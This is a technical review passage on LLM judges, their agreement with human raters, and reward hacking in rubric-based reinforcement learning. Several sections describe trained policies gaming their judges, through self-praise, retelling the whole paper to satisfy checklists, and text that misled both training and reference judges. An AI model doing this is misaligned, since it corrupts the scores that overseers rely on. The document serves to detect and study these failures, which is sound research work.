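The integrity study compared each judge with the consensus of three annotators, but compared the annotators with each other in pairs. This favors the judge, because a consensus contains fewer errors than one person's answers. Suppose each of three annotators is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the others. Two of them agree 82% of the time, and the majority vote of all three is right 97% of the time. A judge that is right on 85% of the questions is less accurate than every annotator, but it agrees with the majority 83% of the time, more often than two annotators agree with each other.

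The two judges in *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also agreed with each other more often than with people. They gave the same verdict on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, while each matched the human consensus on about 91% of the audited responses. If each judge disagreed with the consensus independently of the other, the two would agree at most about 84% of the time. They must therefore disagree with people largely on the same responses, so using a second judge adds less evidence than it seems to.

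In the exam study, the judge disagreed with the first reviewer on 10.5% of items, nearly twice as often as the second reviewer did. In most of its errors, the judge gave credit that people withheld. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as the preferable direction of bias for a benchmark that ranks models, but it is the more dangerous direction for a judge used in training.

Average agreement can also hide very weak agreement on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three LLM judges rate replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Their majority vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than the best single judge (0.75). By criterion, kappa ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". A policy can therefore gain points on a criterion where the judge agrees poorly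 with people, even when average agreement looks acceptable.

OpenAI's HealthBench paper (2025) compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had marked whether answers met a set of widely agreed criteria. It used macro F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria so that a grader can't score well by marking everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. This is good evidence that it applies a criterion about as a doctor would. But here, as in the exam and integrity studies, the people applied the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement can't show whether a rubric leaves out something important.

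### Tasks that depend on taste

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that made AI judges popular, put 80 two-turn questions to six chatbots and asked experts which answers they preferred overall. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. For two checkpoints of one model, agreement should be near the low end of that range.

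Many MT-Bench questions involve mathematics, code or facts, where one answer is often plainly wrong. This is less common in fiction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, counting the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose that story 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%, and small open models without this training scored 56% to 60%.

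In Fein and colleagues' original pairs of stories, the more popular story was also the longer one 65% of the time, so always picking the longer story would have beaten those small judges. They therefore dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this balancing still reached 70% accuracy on the balanced test, but it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

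Upvotes also reflect popularity and the tastes of Reddit's users. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) instead used trained annotators to build WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with serious language errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and pairs that differed greatly in length. Three annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair stayed in the set if at least two of them preferred the same text and the scores were at least a point apart.

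Without the obvious clues, 14 judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best result, 68.7% on the English pairs, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%. A perfect score may not be a fair standard, since some pairs had a dissenting annotator. The judges were also 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The same study makes a stronger claim about trained reward models, reporting 81.8% for those that write out their reasoning and 52.7% for those that only output a number. But the 81.8% is one model's result in English, and the three reasoning models average about 65% over both languages. Two of the four number-only models also have almost identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Fein and colleagues found the opposite on their stories, where adding written reasoning lowered a trained reward model's accuracy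 to 72%. It is still unclear whether reasoning helps a judge of fiction.

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI judge each read 30 pairs of stories and answer an easy question, which story followed the instructions better, and a hard one, which was better written. Weighted kappa between the two was 0.544 for following instructions and 0.078 for creative quality. On quality, they picked the same story or both called a tie in only 12 of the 30 pairs (40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%). The sample is small, and each pair had only one human rater.

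When Singh and colleagues reversed the order of the stories, the judge's verdict on quality stayed the same 83% of the time, more often than its verdict on instructions did. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't explain why the judge disagreed with people.

People may not agree with each other either. In a separate part of the study, three raters scored 100 stories on five qualities, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.23 for craft down to 0.04 for originality. Agreement this low limits how closely any judge can match the individual raters. Averaging the three raters' scores still gave a usable signal, with Spearman correlations with the automated scores between 0.44 and 0.63, depending on the quality. Both the automated scores and the human ratings for structure were higher when the model received all its instructions at once. For originality, the automated scores were slightly higher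 in the other condition, while the human ratings leaned the opposite way without a clear result.

### When a judge can stand in for an annotator

If people disagree this much, a fixed threshold such as a kappa of 0.8 makes little sense. Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether a judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and runs as follows:

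1. Leave one annotator out.
2. On each item, check whether the judge or the left-out annotator comes closer to the verdicts of the others.
3. Compute the share of items on which the judge is at least as close, $\rho_J$, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close, $\rho_H$. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether $\rho_J>\rho_H-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person.
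5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for multiple testing.

The judge passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more. The allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose the judge is closer on 10 of 100 items, the annotator is closer on 15, and the other 75 are ties. Then $\rho_J$ is 0.85 and $\rho_H$ is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge wins clearly (p is about 0.002), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p is about 0.16).

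*DeepSurvey* used a simpler version of the idea. It replaced one expert on the panel with a judge and recalculated Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters. The value was 0.640 with the judge and 0.658 with people only. The paper reports no significance test and does not state how large a difference would be acceptable, so readers have to decide whether this one is small.

Calderon and colleagues' test is clearly better than reporting kappa alone, but passing it means less than the test's name suggests. If annotators hardly agree, as on originality in the story study, even a judge that guesses would match the group about as well as its members do, and would pass given enough items. The result also applies only to items like those in the sample.

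### Expert writing as a known answer

Another way to check a judge is to give it pairs in which the better text is already known. This requires no new human ratings, and the pairs can be very easy. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked small judges of 7 billion parameters to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when the prompt asked which was "better". When "better" was changed to "more creative", the two raw models still passed, but the test was failed by all the judges that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. One judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Larger judges may not share this fault.

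Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, tested a harder comparison. They removed one section from well-written computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the replacements against the published sections, reading each pair in both orders. They preferred the model-written text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 generated for each section, the model-written text scored higher every time.

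This counts as a failure only if the published sections really are better, which Li and colleagues assume. Their explanation for why the rubrics went wrong is plausible. The generated rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored higher if it retold the whole paper. Experts lose points because they deliberately leave most of that out.

Li and colleagues then fitted the rubrics to expert writing, using eight papers and holding out five. After each round, a second model rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics based on where the expert's section had lost. The aim was to raise the expert's score relative to that of the model-written section without relying on superficial signs of authorship. On the held-out papers, the expert's average score went from 4.2 points below that of the model-written sections to 2.8 points above it at the best round.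 The fitted rubrics reward selectiveness, concision and sticking to the section's purpose.

Such a rubric might reward human authorship instead of good writing. To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of three quality levels. The human papers led by 1.39 points when they were high quality, 0.95 when medium and 0.37 when low. The larger lead for better papers suggests that the rubrics do respond to quality. But even the low-quality papers outscored GPT-5.6, which would also happen if the rubrics partly penalised prose for being machine-written.

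The next step was to train a model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the fitted rubrics. On a scale where the human original scores 10, a reference judge, GPT-5.6, gave these results:

| Task | Base model | Trained policy | Blind human preference, trained to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 16 to 2 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | none reported |

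Human raters therefore confirmed two of the three gains, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either result. The weakness is that the raters were the paper's authors. They couldn't see which model wrote which text, but they knew what the rubrics reward. They complained mainly that the base model's paper sections read like miniature versions of the whole paper, which is the same fault the rubrics had come to penalize. Outside readers might weigh that fault differently.

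The human comparisons also covered only the trained policy and its base model, so they don't support the rubric's ranking of the trained policy above every frontier model tested on paper sections and stories. Training also increased the average sentence length in the stories from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, a change the rubric score didn't capture. Adding a reward computed directly from features such as sentence length reduced the average to 20 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

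### Agreement before and after optimisation

Apart from these last comparisons, the agreement figures above were measured on answers that nobody had optimised against the judge. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the judge's kappa with people falls from 0.84 on the base model's answers to 0.56 on the trained policy's. A developer who ran the agreement study before training would report the kappa of 0.84 alongside the false gain of 15 points.

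Fein and colleagues came close to observing such a drop. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Choosing the top-scoring story out of 64 is a mild form of optimisation against the reward model. The pairs should also have been easy to judge, because the two stories were at opposite ends of the model's ranking. Yet crowd workers chose the higher-scoring story only 57% of the time and the other story 41%, whereas the reward model's accuracy on Reddit stories was 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge on the Reddit pairs, performed at chance on these new pairs.

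Optimisation may not be the only cause. Ratings from single crowd workers are noisier than pooled upvotes, and stories from the same two models may differ less than stories by different people. But reinforcement learning applies far more optimisation pressure than choosing one output from 64, and policies have still learned to reward hack when trained against judges that had agreed well with people.

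## Training runs rescored by a second judge

To track how a judge's errors change during training, experimenters save checkpoints of the policy and have each one answer the same test prompts. The training judge and a reference judge, usually from another developer, then score every answer using the same rubric. The experimenters plot both judges' scores against training steps.

If both judges' scores rise together during training, the reference judge's scores support the gain. If only the training judge's scores rise, the policy is probably being rewarded for changes that a better judge would not score higher. If the reference judge's scores fall, the answers may be getting worse while the reward rises.

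Write $\Delta S_T$ and $\Delta S_R$ for the gains according to the training judge and the reference judge, and $\Delta B_T$ and $\Delta B_R$ for the changes in their biases. Both gains contain the same change in quality, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta S_T-\Delta S_R=\Delta B_T-\Delta B_R$$

Suppose the training judge's scores rise by 0.15 and the reference judge's by 0.05. The training judge's bias has then grown by 0.10 more than the reference judge's. If the reference judge's bias hasn't changed, the real gain is 0.05. If training has also inflated the reference judge's scores, the real gain is less than 0.05, and there may be none. Gaps in the rubric distort both judges' scores by the same amount, so this comparison can't detect them.

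### The original experiment

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. They needed far more measurements than they could afford to buy from human raters, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

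They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the distribution of answers hasn't changed and grows as the distribution moves away from its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

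With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The score starts at 0 for the untrained policy. $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers raises the small model's score but lowers the gold score.

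Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, not by deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, before they ran the experiment up to 60,000, and it still predicted the gold score well over the larger range.

They found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, as were those trained on more comparisons. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion but did not exploit the reward model any more. Penalizing movement away from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping training early.

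The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

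In the 2022 experiment, the gold model is correct by definition, because the small models were supposed to learn its preferences. A reference judge in a real training run can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. They also warned that it might not carry over to real settings, because different reward models make correlated errors.

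### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI applied the design to rubric-based training in May 2026. They trained their main policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each subject they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same.

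The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three models from different developers. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

A gap between the two judges' scores mixes old errors with new ones. To isolate what training was teaching the policy at a given time, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

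1. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts, and the training judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.
2. The experimenters list the new credits, meaning the criteria that the judge marks as met now but marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint.
3. The panel marks the same criteria on the same answers. A new credit counts as incorrect only if all three panel judges reject it.
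4. The exploitation rate is the weight of the incorrect new credits divided by the weight of all new credits.

In the car-accident rubric from earlier, suppose the previous checkpoint's answer met none of the four criteria. The current checkpoint writes the long answer, and a careless judge marks all four as met, including the urgent-care criterion, which has a weight of 1.0. If the panel rejects only that credit, the exploitation rate is 1.0 / 2.7, or 37%.

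Now suppose the previous checkpoint had written the short answer, which did tell the patient to seek urgent care. The careless judge marks that criterion as met for both checkpoints, so the credit isn't new and the exploitation rate is 0. The measure therefore misses cases in which the policy stops doing something useful but the judge still gives credit for it. It also misses any error that even one panel judge shares with the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds for these reasons.

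| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

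The rise in the share of new credits that are incorrect is better evidence of reward hacking than the level of that share. On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria, yet 39% of the new credits were already incorrect in the first stretch of training. New credits contain more errors because real progress over 25 steps is small, while the judge can make new mistakes on each new set of answers. Some of the later rise may also come from real progress running out. The strong judge's rate stayed flat, as one would expect if the policy were not getting better at finding that judge's errors.

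Both policies trained with the weak judge improved on the panel's rubric scores, but by much less than the weak judge's own scores implied. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to a peak of 0.357 and ended at 0.353.

HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, showed a similar pattern for the medical runs. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, although their scores work out to 19%. With the strong training judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

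Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The panel's scores were higher for these larger policies, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How the training judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations that the judges had written and described the fault in a sentence, without mentioning the topic. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions. The three types of mistake mentioned earlier had similar shares:

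| Type of failure | Share | Example with the car-accident question |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion accepted as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the answer to name whiplash and explain it, and the answer only names it |
| Something implied treated as stated | 34.6% | The answer describes a serious injury but never says to go to hospital, and the judge assumes that it does |
| Match too loose | 29.4% | The criterion requires a CT scan of the neck, and the answer mentions imaging in general |

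In the most common subtype, which made up 32.9% of all cases, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two is an obvious thing to try, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. If so, it would also be harder to find a reference judge with different weaknesses. However, models described and sorted all of the errors, which may have made the categories look more uniform than they are.

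### A signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy's usual answers are from those it would write if it were given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the experimenters put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same answer without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), the gap is

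$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\,\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\,\big]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more probable. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then $\log 0.40-\log 0.50=-0.22$. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. The policy's answers without the rubric have become closer to those it would write with it.

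In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to tell that the weak runs had passed their best point. The gap didn't simply follow answer length, since it stopped shrinking in the runs with the weak judge, where answers grew most.

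The signal works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can see. Even before training, the panel scored its medical answers 0.75 when the rubric was in its instructions, about twice what any weak-judge checkpoint achieved without it. A model that couldn't follow a visible rubric would have no good answers of its own to use for comparison. The gap also treats rubric-following answers as the target, so, like the panel, it misses any aspect of quality that the rubric leaves out.

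Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap can preserve some quality, but the benefit was small in these runs. Across the three policy sizes in the weak medical setting, checkpoints chosen this way scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on the panel's score. Those chosen by the training judge's score were 0.45% to 1.81% below the best.

### What the panel can establish

Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting. Their intervals reflect variation across test prompts, but not how much the results would change if training were repeated with a different random seed. The rise under the weak judge is unlikely to be due to chance, because the pattern was similar in two subjects and at three policy sizes, but the exact percentages are less certain.

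No person rated the trained policies' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, but on answers written by older GPT-4 models. The panel members reached macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) 0.80, and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) 0.75 to 0.76. The panel is therefore a credible check on the weak judge, but the expert labels give little reason to trust it over the strong judge when they disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong runs may have been correct.

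### Runs with a planted bias

If two judges' scores diverge, the curves alone aren't enough to tell which judge is wrong. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment described earlier because they planted the error themselves, as a bonus for a chosen feature. Their environment, CHERRL, compares the judge's score with the same judge's score without the bonus, so they know that the bonus alone causes any difference between the curves.

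They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average difference between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. For self-praise in the instruction-following run, all 12 pairs put the onset between steps 478 and 492. For a bonus on a particular format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the policy adopted that format gradually.

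In most of the hacked runs, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. A developer who rescores only every few hundred steps could therefore miss the whole transition.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on several benchmarks after training. Training on HealthBench prompts with the plain judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for certain words, and to 43.2 with a bonus for blessing phrases. Reward hacking can thus remove most of a possible gain without making the policy score worse than it did before training.

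The instruction-following runs also suggest that benchmark scores can be misleading. The self-praising policy fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The policy trained without a bonus scored only 8.5 on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for some of the habits that the hacked policies had learned.

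CHERRL can only measure the bias that the experimenters planted. The judge's natural biases, such as any preference for long answers, affect both scores and cancel out. CHERRL is useful for testing detection methods against a known answer, but the speed of hacking in these runs is weak evidence of how fast it develops when nobody has planted a bias.

### Reducing the divergence

To test a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and rescored them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. They used test questions from benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard for the medical runs and ResearchQA for the science runs.

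In the medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The reference judge's score then fell while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, the reference judge's score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Averaged over the last 200 steps, the science policy's answers scored 50% with the reference judge and 88% with the training judge.

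The remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can still reward the same trick.

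| Test and method (8-billion-parameter model) | Best reference score | Average reference score, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak. A developer with access to the reference judge would have done better to stop the ordinary run at its best checkpoint, which scored 67.5%, than to finish training with dropout. That score is slightly too high because it is the best of 30 noisy scores, as explained earlier, but this could hardly account for a ten-point difference. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no reference judge and doesn't know when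 to stop.

The benefit was also uneven. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria made no difference to the average score on HealthBench-Hard.

### Checks on what the judge rewards

Experimenters can sometimes expose a judge's errors by changing its instructions. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training. In one, the model imitated finished answers from a larger model. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the training judge.

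After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the imitation-trained policy's answers, and 1.7% of the other policy's, for containing comments on their own correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric. The experimenters then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, with an explicit instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The imitation-trained policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the other policy's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

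The imitation-trained policy lost about half of its score when the same judge applied the new instruction, so it is very hard to attribute the drop to differences between two judge models. But the new instruction could also have made the judge too strict with honest answers. The other policy is a weak control for this because the judge regraded so few of its answers. Regrading a sample of the base model's answers under the same instruction would be a better test.

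For their final comparisons, Wang, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and required it to quote the passage that met each content-based criterion. They checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. This guards against credit for missing content, although a quoted passage can still contain a false claim.

Both methods help most when the experimenters already know what trick to look for. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a broader approach. The experimenters alter answers in ways that should not affect quality, such as changing the formatting, and check that the meaning has stayed the same. They then compare how much the judge's score changes after these edits with how much it changes after edits to the content. A gain that depends on the formatting is suspect.

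On 1,200 examples labelled by people, the tests had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, so about one warning in four was false and the tests missed about one case in five. That is accurate enough to decide which runs to examine more closely, but a warning alone is not enough reason to reject a gain. When Akter and colleagues used the warnings to adjust training, the policy's win rate with human raters rose by 8.3 points.

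The wider claims warrant some caution. Akter and colleagues also report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and similar tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version by the same team, reports exactly the same figures for a set of six detectors for signs such as abnormal rewards and unusual action sequences. The language-model results are new in the later version, so this overlap doesn't affect them directly, but an independent replication would be valuable.

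### When the reference judge is misled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the two curves led to the wrong conclusion. The team, from Meta and Yale, followed the 2022 design with newer models. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, scored a large collection of answers from 0 to 9. The team used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges, then trained policies against those judges.

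Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. Liu and colleagues trained most of the reasoning judges first to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, called distillation, and then with rewards for matching its scores. They trained some without distillation.

Before using the judges, they measured each one's agreement with the reference judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha:

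| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score of the policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.90 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.86 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.86 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.89 | rose to a high level |

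Agreement did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to clear reward hacking, while the distilled 4B judge, with lower agreement, produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. The two reasoning judges with an alpha of 0.86 led to opposite results. The training judge's own scores eventually came close to the maximum in every setting, so they did not show the difference.

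Making the non-reasoning judges larger only delayed the decline. Rubrics written by the reference judge did not prevent it either, although they raised agreement, especially for a judge that had not been fine-tuned.

The reference scores of policies trained with the distilled reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, on both training and test prompts. By the usual reading of the two curves, these judges had solved the problem. An outside benchmark seemed to confirm the gain. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judged, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3.

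Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of the policy's outputs. Instead of doing the tasks, the policy had learned to produce text that consistently misled the judges into giving high marks. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn about this behavior, but the judge still failed to detect it.

A second experiment used judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. The Llama policy trained with them scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's more technical prompts, close to o3 on both. It had also learned to mislead the judge. The first run's success on one benchmark with one style of judging was therefore not a fluke.

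A likely reason both curves rose is that the distilled training judges had learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning, and probably some of its weaknesses too. In terms of the equation at the start of the section, both biases grew together, so their difference stayed small. Policies trained on the reasoning judges without distillation also hacked the reward, but the reference judge did not share those judges' weaknesses, so the decline was visible in its scores.

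This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that judges from other developers would also have been misled. Only the Llama policies performed this well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B to differences between the base models.

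A drop in the second judge's scores during training is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because errors that both judges share can't easily explain it. Rising scores from both judges are weaker evidence of success because the policy may be exploiting shared errors, especially when the judges are related or the policy has trained for a long time. A panel of judges from several developers reduces this risk, but it can't remove errors that all current models have in common.

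A person can catch a failure as complete as this one by reading a few answers from the final checkpoint. Even if only one answer in ten had misled the judge, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one. Catching subtler faults, such as a wrong dose in a long medical answer, takes a reader with the right expertise.

Reading the answers also matters when the judges appear to be working well. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge runs, both curves rose together and the exploitation rate stayed flat. But in the medical run, the same three panel models mostly preferred the base model's answers when they judged without the rubric.

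## Training runs rescored without the rubric or on other criteria

A second judge that applies the same rubric can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out. In the car-accident example, even a judge that applies the rubric without error scores the dangerous answer higher.

To find such gaps, experimenters have to change how they evaluate the model. They can ask the judge which answer is better overall without showing it the rubric (rubric-free judging), score the answers on criteria not used in training, or give the trained model questions with known answers, such as a multiple-choice exam. But rubric-free judging depends on the judge model's own standard of quality, the new criteria can have gaps too, and an exam doesn't test how well a model writes a long answer.

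### The Scale AI reversal

On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong training judge, in which the exploitation rate had stayed flat. The three panel models read each pair of answers in both orders. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it.

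Excluding ties changes the figures slightly, to 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts. The panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the base model without it on 304 of these prompts, and did the reverse on only 8. Without the rubric, each of the three judges also individually preferred the base model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

The rubric-free judges rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts:

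| Quality | Change after training, medical test prompts | Change after training, HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
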